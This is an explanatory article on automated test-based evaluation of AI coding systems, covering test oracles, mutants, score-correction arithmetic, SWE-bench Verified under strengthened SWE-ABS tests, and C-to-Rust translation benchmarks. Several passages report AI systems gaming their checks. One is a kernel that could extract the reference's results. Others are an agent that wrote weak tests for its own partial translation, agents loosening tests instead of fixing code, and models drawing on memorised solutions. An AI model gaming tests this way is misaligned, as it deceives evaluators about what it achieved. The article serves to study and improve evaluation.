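# Test-based verification of AI systems in code translation, text-to-SQL and robotic control

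## What automated tests can and cannot check

Test-based verification scores an AI system by running what it produces, such as a program, a database query or a robot controller. A script runs each output under fixed conditions and records a pass or a fail, and the system's score is the share of passes. Nobody has to read the output, so it is practical to score thousands of attempts. Developers use the method both to rank finished systems and to train new ones.

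In program repair, the best-known application of test-based verification, a model receives a report of a bug in real software, edits the code, and earns credit if the project's tests then pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make those tests stricter and states that the method applies wherever automated tests can verify correctness, including code translation, text-to-SQL (turning a question in ordinary language into a database query) and robotic control. Whether this is right depends on what a test needs to work, and these three tasks meet those needs to very different degrees.

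### One small program

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, break a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, its output, and an oracle, which is whatever supplies the expected result. Their running example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A year qualifies if it divides by 4, except that century years qualify only if they divide by 400. In the programming language Python, where `%` gives the remainder of a division, a correct version takes two lines:

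```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) might use these lines as its reference solution, the answer that counts as correct. Suppose a model is asked for the same function and writes only `year % 4 == 0`. This code gives the right answers for 2023 and 2024, so it passes if those are the only inputs tested. This is a false acceptance, an incorrect output that passes the tests. The input 1900 exposes the mistake, since the expected result is false and the model's function returns true. A false rejection is a correct output that fails the tests, which would happen here if the test writer believed 1900 was a leap year.

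Mughal and Bilal count seven possible sources for an expected result like the one for 1900, including a written specification, a separate implementation, an earlier version of the same program and a person's judgement. Testers who use a program's present behaviour as the standard can detect later changes but not existing bugs. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) also points out that one engineer's oracle, or standard for correct results, may differ from another's. A historian who works with the Julian calendar would count 1500 as a leap year, but the function above returns false for it.

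When nobody knows the expected result, testers use partial oracles, which can detect some wrong outputs but not all. An assertion states a property that every output must have, for instance that any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4. A metamorphic relation states how the outputs of two or more runs of the same program must be related, for instance that years 400 apart must get the same answer. Differential testing runs two programs that should agree and treats any disagreement as a sign of a bug.

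### Measuring the tests themselves

The simplest measure of a set of tests is coverage, the share of the program's code that runs during testing. A single test with the input 2024 runs all the code in the model's faulty function. Full coverage is therefore weak evidence that a program is right, although low coverage is still a warning.

Mutants give better evidence. A mutant is a deliberately altered version of a correct program, and if one that contains an error still passes, the tests have a gap. Changing 400 to 200 in the reference solution for leap years produces a mutant that passes on 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, which looks like a thorough set, but fails on 1800. Not every alteration introduces an error, though. Changing 100 to 25 and 400 to 16 makes the function look wrong, but it still returns the right answer for every year because the first condition already guarantees that the year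 is divisible by 4. The two versions are functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same result on every permitted input, so no test can or should distinguish them.

*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses mutants to test the official check in KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one numerical operation on a graphics processor. KernelBench runs each kernel on a few random inputs and checks that its output matches that of a reference implementation within a tolerance. Du and colleagues made 10,303 mutants by altering correct kernels for 188 problems. To exclude harmless alterations, they scored only the 7,384 mutants for which they had found a valid input that proved the fault. The official check missed 16.9% of these. It missed 8.7% of plain arithmetic faults, such as a plus turned into a minus, but 78.6% of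 numerical precision faults.

A test can pass a wrong program when its tolerance is much larger than the correct values. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. When the list has 393,216 entries, the average share is about 2.5 millionths, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes a test with a tolerance of 0.01. More random inputs would not help, because KernelBench draws them between 0 and 1, and every softmax of that length then has tiny entries. Since these inputs are never negative, a kernel can also omit the step that replaces negative numbers with zero and still pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) had already found that some KernelBench tasks ask for functions that hardly respond to the random inputs, including the mean of a softmax, which is the same number whatever the input. It estimated that the benchmark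 overstated the correctness of generated kernels by 31%.

How strong a set of tests appears also depends on which wrong programs it is tried on. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, collected incorrect submissions to programming contests and recorded which tests each one failed. Most shared a few trivial errors, so even mediocre tests caught a large proportion of them. The researchers then kept a small selection whose failure patterns differed as much as possible. The best methods for generating tests caught only about 60% of that selection.

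### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

If a test is right, every correct program passes it, so passing is necessary for correctness. But in practice a test can contain a wrong expected result, require something that isn't part of the task, or be too strict. For example, two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order will round differently, and with very large inputs of mixed sign the difference can exceed the tolerance. When Du and colleagues rebuilt a published recipe for tougher random testing, their version rejected correct kernels 107 times.

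Passing a finite set of tests does not prove that a program is correct. A function can pass any fixed list of tests by storing the expected answers for the tested inputs and returning false for all others.

Tests cannot be replaced by a general method for deciding whether a model's program is equivalent to the reference solution, because no such method can exist. For any program P, one can write a program Q that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has finished by then and 0 otherwise. Q is equivalent to a program that always returns 0 exactly if P never finishes. A general method for deciding equivalence would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

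Program equivalence is undecidable in general, but it can be decided in many particular cases. The code of the leap-year functions above shows that their answers depend only on the year's remainder after division by 400, so testing two of them on 400 consecutive years settles whether they are equivalent. A script that only runs programs cannot make this argument, because it does not examine their code. It can prove that two programs are not equivalent by finding one input on which they differ, but agreement on even a million inputs does not prove that they will agree on the next one.

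### What makes a task testable

A test score means little unless four conditions hold. A computer must be able to run the output. There must be a source for the expected result. The evaluator must be able to reset the environment so that one run does not affect the next. Repeated runs must either agree or vary in a way that averaging can account for.

| Task | What runs | Source of the expected result | Reset | Do repeated runs agree? |
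|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | The generated function or program | Expected outputs from the problem's author, or a reference solution | Easy: start a fresh process | Usually |
| Program repair | The whole project with the model's edit | Tests that developers wrote for their own fix | Restore a saved copy of the project | Mostly; some tests depend on timing |
| Code translation | The translated program | The original program, or tests carried over from it | Easy, unless the program changes files or calls outside services | Usually; clocks and random numbers cause differences |
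| Text-to-SQL | The generated query, on a test database | The result of a reference query | Restore a copy of the database | Yes, except for row order where the question fixes none |
| Robot control | A controller, for one whole attempt at a task | A condition on the state of the world, such as "the cup is on the plate" | Immediate in simulation; by hand and inexact on a real robot | No; evaluators average many attempts |
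| GPU kernels | The kernel, on random inputs | A reference implementation and a tolerance | Clear the memory between runs | Nearly; rounding and thread timing vary |
| Open-ended advice | Nothing | A judgement by a person or a model, often against a list of criteria | Not applicable | Judges vary, and averaging leaves their shared biases in place |

Text-to-SQL benchmarks have an oracle for judging the answer to every question, but these oracles can be unreliable in practice. *SALUS* (2026), an automated audit of such benchmarks, estimated an error rate of 37% in the development set of BIRD, one of the main ones. At that rate, BIRD's ranking cannot distinguish the top system from the next 20.

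Resetting matters even for GPU kernels, where it looks trivial. *Establishing Best Practices* noted that KernelBench runs the reference kernel immediately before the generated one, so a model could write a program that extracts the reference's results instead of computing its own.

Imperfect repeatability is a milder problem. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) tested 2,638 kernels with both the KernelBench check and a stricter one. In one full run, 1,487 kernels passed only the KernelBench check and 14 passed only the stricter one. In a second run, the counts were 1,482 and 15. The results for 126 kernels differed measurably from run to run. Differences of that size barely affect the totals, but they can change whether a particular kernel passes.

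Automated tests cannot check open-ended advice because there is nothing to run. Evaluators instead use a language model as a judge, usually with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic checking. In one, a weak judge, measured against a panel of stronger models, wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly denied 6.8% of met ones on medical questions. On science questions, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. Some judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Using a more accurate judge does not fix a rubric that lists the wrong criteria.

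### Tests and machine-checked proof

For some tasks, a formal proof can cover every case. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. For example, one could state in Lean that, for every whole number, the leap-year function returns true exactly when the calendar rule holds. An accepted proof would establish this for every year, including those no one would think to test.

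With a formal proof, the weak point is the statement being proved. If that statement defines leap years but omits the exception for years divisible by 400, a function that wrongly treats 2000 as a common year can still have a valid proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows what software can check in a proof and what a reader still has to judge. Levent Alpöge released it in November 2026 as 175,187 machine-written Lean files, with no accompanying paper. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the archive in 52 hours and drew this distinction. Lean's kernel checks whether the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, and independent checkers, which others had already run, test whether the kernel itself is sound. A person still has to check the statement, which takes a few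 lines: every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and leaving aside the point 1. Those lines come from Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, rather than from Alpöge's archive. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported on the formal statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have altered it to suit the proof.

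Nielsen had objected that one geometric condition in the proof was defined as "true", and concluded that the whole proof was empty. Schiller confirmed that the condition is there, among the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems on which the result rests, but showed that Nielsen's conclusion does not follow, because a valid derivation stays valid even if one of its steps does nothing. A test that does nothing does weaken a test suite, because it leaves one fewer thing checked.

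Formal statements written in bulk get less scrutiny than the statement of a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of problems that developers use to score theorem-proving models. One linear algebra exercise had lost the requirement that a space be finite-dimensional, which the result needs. Other statements were wrong because 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers in Lean. An early version of another problem had contradictory assumptions, so any conclusion followed from them. Automatic checks over about 10,000 problems produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. The collections overlap, so these counts are not an error rate, but they are large enough to show that checking answers with a kernel does not by itself make a benchmark reliable.

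### From error rates to scores

How much false acceptances and false rejections distort a score is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let s be the true success rate of a system, a the false acceptance rate (the share of its incorrect outputs that pass) and b the false rejection rate (the share of its correct outputs that fail). Out of many outputs, a fraction s is correct, and 1 − b of those pass. A fraction 1 − s is incorrect, and a of those pass. The measured score m is the sum:

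m = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

Collecting the terms in s gives

m = a + (1 − a − b)s

The factor 1 − a − b is the pass rate of correct outputs, 1 − b, minus the pass rate of incorrect ones, a, so it measures how well the tests distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi give the same relation for the rewards models receive in training, where the factor is called Youden's index.

If tests pass 30% of incorrect outputs (a = 0.3) and fail 10% of correct ones (b = 0.1), a system with a true success rate of 60% scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, and one with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. Both scores are too high, and the gap shrinks from ten points to six because the tests' discriminative power, 1 − a − b, is 0.6. If the tasks are independent, an evaluator needs about 2.6 times as many of them as with error-free tests to detect the difference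 with the same confidence. If the discriminative power were zero, both systems would score the same, and if it were negative, the worse system would score higher.

The two kinds of error usually occur at different rates. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, programs that compare a final answer with an answer key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. One such checker for mathematics rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Tests that run code err mostly by accepting incorrect outputs, so they inflate the scores of weak systems most, because weak systems produce more incorrect outputs that the tests could accept.

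With a and b in hand, one can solve the equation for the true rate:

s = (m − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the better system above, (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 gives back 0.6. *Catching One in Five* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and warns that without measured error rates, the true rate is unknown even when the reported rate is zero. Measuring these error rates requires people to label a sample of outputs by hand. As *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states, the correction also assumes that the error rates are the same across everything being judged.

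That assumption can produce wrong rankings, because the false acceptance rate depends on the kinds of mistakes a system makes as well as on the tests. If b is 0.1 for both systems, but a is 0.1 for the better one and 0.4 for the worse, the better system scores 0.54 + 0.04 = 58% and the worse scores 0.45 + 0.20 = 65%. With the other values unchanged, the worse system ranks higher whenever its false acceptance rate is above 0.26.

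Some evidence suggests that the rate varies this much, though not always in a direction that would reverse a ranking. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak generators and only 17% from strong ones. That checker inflates the stronger systems' scores more, so the gap between strong and weak looks wider than it is. For a reversal, the tests must miss more of the weaker system's mistakes, as they might if its developers had trained it against similar tests. Rankings do change in practice. The top repair agent fell to fifth place when Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests.

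### Tests that mislead

Discriminative power also has a definition for a single test. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, start from a setting in which a model writes many candidate programs for one problem and also writes the tests, so that either may be wrong. For test j they define

α_j = the probability that a correct program passes

β_j = the probability that an incorrect program passes

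δ_j = α_j − β_j

A test is informative if δ_j is above zero, uninformative if it is zero, and misleading if it is below zero, meaning that incorrect programs pass it more often than correct ones. For the leap-year function, the input 1900 with the expected result false is informative. The input 2024 is uninformative if every candidate gets it right. The input 1900 with the expected result true is misleading, because every correct program fails and programs that check only divisibility by 4 pass.

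A wrong test can still help to sort good candidates from bad. For example, a test might require an error message for negative years, which the task never mentioned. If 60% of the correct programs produce one and only 20% of the incorrect ones do, δ_j is 0.4, and the test is still useful. But misleading tests are common. Among model-written tests that at least one candidate passed and at least one failed, Sun and colleagues found that 18.8% were misleading on HumanEval and 26.3% on MBPP, two standard collections of short programming problems.

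The damage done by misleading tests depends on how an evaluator combines the results. If the candidate that passes the most tests wins, the informative tests can outweigh a few misleading ones. Most benchmarks instead require an output to pass every test. Under that rule, an extra test can never raise the false acceptance rate or lower the false rejection rate, so a single test that expects 1900 to be a leap year makes every correct program fail, however good the other tests are.

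Computing δ_j directly requires knowing which programs are correct. Sun and colleagues avoid this by holding out one test, ranking the candidates by their results on all the others, and checking whether the candidates that pass the held-out test rank higher. They prove that the expected agreement between the held-out test and the ranking, measured relative to chance, is proportional to δ_j. Weighting the tests based on this agreement raised the share of HumanEval problems on which the top-ranked candidate was correct from 80.5%, with equal votes, to 84.2%. The method needs tests that are informative on average, because otherwise the ranking is unreliable. On the 14 MBPP problems with the worst tests, equal votes and both versions of the weighting each picked a correct program at most once.

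## Program repair: SWE-bench Verified under stronger tests

Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 program-repair tasks that AI companies used for about two years as the standard measure of coding ability. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or change request filed on the code-hosting site GitHub for one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer later resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that contained a fix and new tests. A model receives only the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce its own patch, a set of edits to that code. The developer's fix serves as the reference patch. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) counts 231 tasks from the web framework Django, nearly half the total, and one from Flask, another web framework.

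### How a patch earns a pass

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark is scored. A script applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass once the issue is resolved. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the reference patch, and check that the model's patch has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test.

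The script also has to extract the results correctly from the test log, which it searches for certain patterns. In one Django task it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found errors of this kind in the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks. Correcting the script showed that 79 patches that had counted as passes were failures.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaner subset of the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks, and the review removed tasks with unclear descriptions or with tests that would reject a correct fix. It did not target tests that accept wrong patches.

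A developer who writes tests for a pull request usually wants to confirm that an existing fix works and that the bug does not return. Tests can do that well and still be poor at separating correct from incorrect patches written by thirty different AI systems. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, cites results from SWEPatchTest, a benchmark for model-written tests. One system wrote tests that failed before the reference patch and passed after it on 59.29% of tasks. Its tests met a stricter criterion on only 9.21% of tasks, where they also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled incorrect one. No other system in the main comparison did better on the stricter criterion. The benchmark labelled patches correct or incorrect using the source benchmarks' own tests, so some labels may be wrong.

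### Plausible patches and correct ones

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests and correct if it resolves the problem. A plausible but incorrect patch is a false acceptance. The distinction became a central concern after *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the output of three repair systems. The best known, GenProg, searched through edits to a program until it found some that passed the tests.

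GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only two. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches gave the right outputs even on the test inputs, because some test scripts checked only that the program had finished without an error code. Of the 110 plausible patches, meaning those that did give the right outputs on the test inputs, 104 had the same effect as deleting functionality. If a feature crashes and few tests use it, a program without the feature can pass.

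Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two. They also reran GenProg on the cases it had got wrong, with repaired scripts and additional tests, and it produced no patches. Qi and colleagues concluded that tests good enough for human developers, who understand the program they are changing, may not be good enough for automated systems that have less context.

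### How SWE-ABS builds stronger tests

Current models write far better patches than GenProg did, but developers' tests still have gaps. One task was to make Django pass the password to PostgreSQL's command-line client through the environment variable PGPASSWORD. Python accepts only text as the value of an environment variable, so the reference patch stores `str(passwd)`, which converts the password to text. Twenty-five patches from AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) stored `passwd` without converting it. They passed because the developer's test used only a text password, "secret". They fail a new test that uses a number as the password.

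SWE-ABS uses the language model GPT-5 to write such tests in six steps. The first four steps look for relevant code that the tests do not run, and the last two look for wrong behaviour that they do not detect.

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developer's tests, and drafts new tests for as many unusual cases as it can. The reference patch has to pass them.
2. It revises drafts that depend on details of the reference patch. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, one draft required an exact error message. The revised test checks only for a few essential words and the names of the columns concerned.
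3. A program analysis called slicing finds the relevant code. It starts from the lines that the reference patch changed and follows their variables back to where the code sets them and forward to where the code uses them. It stays within one function or class, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the project.
4. A coverage tool lists the relevant lines that the new tests do not run, and GPT-5 adds tests that run them.
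5. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants of the reference patch, which should behave wrongly and still pass the developer's tests. In another Astropy task, a file reader had to recognise the marker NO in any mixture of capital and small letters. A mutant that recognised only "NO" and "no" passed, because no test tried "No". Three model judgements, decided by majority, settle whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it is functionally equivalent to the reference patch.
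6. If a wrong mutant also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes a further test that the mutant fails and the reference patch passes. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

### What the stronger tests changed

Yu and colleagues took the top 30 systems on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025 and collected their 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The runner-up, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, fell less, to 65.40%, and took first place. All 30 systems changed position.

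| New tests | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Passing patches rejected | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 of 11,041 | 0.70 points |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks with over-specific tests | 206 of 500 | 1,683 of 11,041 | 11.22 points |
| SWE-ABS, with those tests corrected | 251 of 500 | 2,184 of 11,041 | 14.56 points |

These counts also give a rough false acceptance rate for the original tests. Thirty systems with 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If those and the 2,184 newly rejected patches are all incorrect, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 incorrect patches, about 36%. If this rate were the same for every system, the original scores would have understated the true differences between systems by more than a third.

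UTBoost, an earlier method with the same first author, also has a language model write new tests. It runs these tests on the reference patch and an AI system's patch, and human reviewers examine any difference in the results. It exposed a weak test in a task from the plotting library Seaborn, which required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The developer's test left out values of both x and y, so a patch that raised an error when only one was missing still passed. On a leaderboard from December 2024, Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests, and 92 wrong patches among the 584 that had passed those tests.

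Slicing and mutants explain only part of the large gap between the two methods in the table. UTBoost's published tests came from GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5 and worked from the issue and the developer's tests without the reference patch. When Yu and colleagues measured the steps of SWE-ABS separately, the first drafts of the tests alone lowered the average score by 10.34 points. Covering untested lines brought the drop to 11.30 points, and the mutants brought it to 14.56. Most of the drop therefore came from having a strong model write tests with access to the reference patch, although mutants exposed weak tests in a further 53 tasks.

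SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark of the same design. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, and a typical fix changes 107 lines in four files. The best system in Yu and colleagues' data scored only 45.89% on it. New tests for a sample of 150 Pro tasks lowered scores by 16.46 points on average, slightly more than on Verified. So a hard task can still have weak tests, because the difficulty of writing a fix doesn't determine which mistakes the tests detect. The two drops are not strictly comparable, because Yu and colleagues sampled only Pro tasks that at least one system had passed, whereas the 500 Verified tasks include some that none had passed.

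### Are the rejected patches wrong?

Adding tests cannot raise the scores of a fixed set of patches, so a drop does not show that the tests have improved. That depends on whether the 2,184 rejected patches are incorrect. Some clearly are. In one Django task, a "save as new" button was supposed to appear for users with permission to add records, but an agent's patch also required permission to change records, so it hid the button from people who should have seen it. The password example is less clear because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords. Whether that patch is wrong depends on whether Django should accept them.

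Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 of them required incidental details of the reference patch, despite the step meant to prevent this. In a task from the testing tool pytest, the bug was a crash when the program displayed raw bytes. The reference patch happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required every solution to do the same. The researchers revised or removed such tests before computing their main results. Excluding all the new tests for those 53 tasks still gives a drop of 11.22 points, which is safer to quote because it does not depend on the corrections.

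The paper describes 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, as a false-negative rate. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The paper gives no figure for the latter. Its authors read 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error: 47 had faulty logic, 35 solved only part of the problem, and the rest had smaller faults such as wrong data types. They did not estimate how many of the rejections were mistaken.

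The equivalence votes seem to be a smaller problem, since the models' verdicts matched human labels for 98 of 100 sampled mutants. Still, if the models wrongly label a correct mutant as faulty, SWE-ABS will write a test to reject it, and that test may also reject correct patches that work the same way.

Wu and colleagues describe PatchDiff, a study of 877 plausible patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Model-written tests showed that 260 of these behaved differently from the reference patch. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand, with the option of answering "uncertain". They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. For many disputed patches, then, the issue may not specify the correct behaviour. A test that still passes or fails such a patch uses the developer's choice as the requirement.

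*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that many passing patches are flawed. Ma and colleagues used AI agents to write a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks, which states the required behaviour precisely enough for software to verify a program against it. Of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test, about a quarter violated the specification on at least one input. That is close to the share Yu and colleagues found, but for a newer model. However, the agents could see the reference patch when they wrote the specifications, so both studies may have treated some of its quirks as requirements. When the model received a correct specification along with the task, its success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1%, so many of its failures probably came from task descriptions that didn't state exactly what the developers wanted.

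### Correct patches that fail

SWE-ABS does not identify correct patches that the original tests rejected, because Yu and colleagues re-examined only patches that had passed. OpenAI considered such false rejections serious enough to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

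The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforced an implementation detail. The tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a valid patch that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour outside the task. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests check all three although the task describes only one. The auditors had selected tasks that were difficult for o3, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the fault rate across the whole benchmark. However, the faulty tasks they found, about 82, alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

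OpenAI's other reason was contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks and their solutions in a model's training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or reference patches from memory. Contamination makes over-specific tests easier to pass, because a model that has memorized the developer's fix can supply the names that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django.

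OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. Over-strict tests and missing requirements were again among the main faults. Reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass, and they chose this fault most often in 9.4% of all tasks. Yu and colleagues found that at least one passing patch failed their new tests in 65% of the Pro tasks they sampled. This share is much higher, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's reviewers examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, and the 9.4% excludes tasks where they chose another fault more often.

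Both benchmarks are still in use. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that AI companies have published scores on them with footnotes about possible memorisation, and that OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual Pro tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revised version that changes 102 of the 731 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

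### What the method needs in other domains

Yu and colleagues tested their method only on program repair, but they claim it carries over to code translation, text-to-SQL and robotic control. To work on those tasks, it needs a correct reference, new inputs that are easy to generate, and a way to know that a mutant is wrong. A task can be automatically testable without having all three.

SWE-ABS depends on a correct reference patch because GPT-5 sees that patch when it writes the new tests, and SWE-ABS keeps only the tests that the patch passes. If the patch contains a mistake, the new tests can require that mistake, and making them stricter then makes them worse. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not work when only a description of the problem is available.

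New inputs are cheap in program repair. In the password example, the new input is a single number, and the whole procedure costs about $2.50 and takes 18.5 minutes per task. In text-to-SQL, a new input is a database on which two queries return different results. For a robot controller, it is a new arrangement of objects, and testing the controller on it takes at least one complete attempt at the task.

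A mutant can behave differently from the original program and still be correct. For example, a robot controller altered to approach a cup from the left instead of the right is still correct if the cup ends up on the plate. An altered query may also return the same rows as the original on every database that the application's rules permit, in which case no test should reject it.

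## Translating C libraries to Rust: CRUST-Bench

Code translation rewrites a program in another language while keeping its behaviour. It is easier to test than program repair because the source program already works, so an evaluator can run that program on any input and use its output as the expected result. In a repair task, the original program contains the bug, so its output may be wrong.

The source program is a good but imperfect oracle. In C, the language of much of the world's system software, programmers manage memory themselves. A C function that reads past the end of an array may return whatever is stored there, and a translation should not reproduce that. Such errors are the main reason for moving C code to Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects programs that could misuse memory. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft report that traced 70% of catalogued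 vulnerabilities to memory corruption.

### From matching text to running code

Until about 2020, researchers mostly scored a code translation by comparing its text with a reference translation. The usual measure was BLEU, which came from human-language translation and counts the short sequences of symbols that two texts share. BLEU is a poor guide for code because replacing one `<` with `<=` barely changes the text but can make the program wrong. A correct translation that uses a different kind of loop may also share little text with the reference.

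In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) compared results instead. Their model, TransCoder, translated single functions between C++, Java and Python. For testing, they collected 852 parallel functions from GeeksforGeeks, a website with programming problems and solutions in several languages. Their measure, computational accuracy, is the share of translated functions that return the same output on every test input as a human-written reference in the target language. Because both functions are in the same language, a script can compare their outputs directly.

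*Code Translation with Compiler Representations* (2022) extended the measure to Rust. A baseline TransCoder scored 63.3% from C++ to Java but only 18.2% from C++ to Rust. *The test set for the TransCoder system* (2020) had already reported that the original test set left out many language features, so TransCoder's accuracy on programs that use them was unknown. Website exercises are also short and self-contained, and most take numbers, strings or arrays, which have close counterparts in every common language.

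### Tests in the wrong language

A C library is harder to compare with its translation. A C function that looks up a name in a table might return −1 if the name is missing and otherwise write the answer to a memory address that the caller supplies. A Rust programmer would return an `Option`, which holds either an answer or nothing. C functions that free memory often have no Rust counterpart, because Rust frees memory automatically. The library's C tests call functions that no longer exist in the same form, so somebody has to translate the tests too.

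A wrapper that lets C code call the Rust functions would allow the original tests to run unchanged. But Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* notes that such wrappers often need `unsafe` blocks, sections of Rust code that may perform operations the compiler cannot check.

A system that translates both the code and its tests controls its own score. Farrukh and colleagues asked a coding agent, with a single prompt, to translate LTRE, a C library for matching text patterns. The translation compiled and passed all its tests, but it contained only 64.4% of the functions and had 12 tests, compared with about 450 test cases in the C version. Several of the 12 passed only because they ran unfinished code.

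More complete test suites can still favour the system that wrote them. Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues (2026), in *ReCodeAgent*, warn that an agent responsible for both code and tests may loosen a test instead of fixing the code, so they assign validation to a separate agent. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) swapped tests between two systems, RustPrint and Claude Code, and used another agent to adapt each test to the other system's code. Claude Code did considerably worse on RustPrint's tests than on its own. Over both sets it averaged 79.85%, against 98.70% for RustPrint with GPT-5.4. Some of Claude Code's failures may be due to RustPrint's tests, which can carry over RustPrint's mistakes or design choices.

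### What CRUST-Bench asks for

In CRUST-Bench (2025), people settle these questions in advance. The benchmark contains 100 C projects, including programming-language tools, algorithm libraries and system utilities. The 24 that Farrukh and colleagues used, most of them chosen for their size, range from 213 to 3,621 lines. For each project, the benchmark's developers wrote an interface in safe Rust, which fixes the data types and the name, inputs and output of each function. They also supplied Rust tests that call those functions.

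A model receives the C source and the Rust interface and writes the function bodies. Its instructions require one Rust file for each C file and the exact signatures in the interface, and forbid `unsafe` blocks and calls to C libraries. A translation builds if the Rust compiler accepts the project, and it passes if the tests then succeed.

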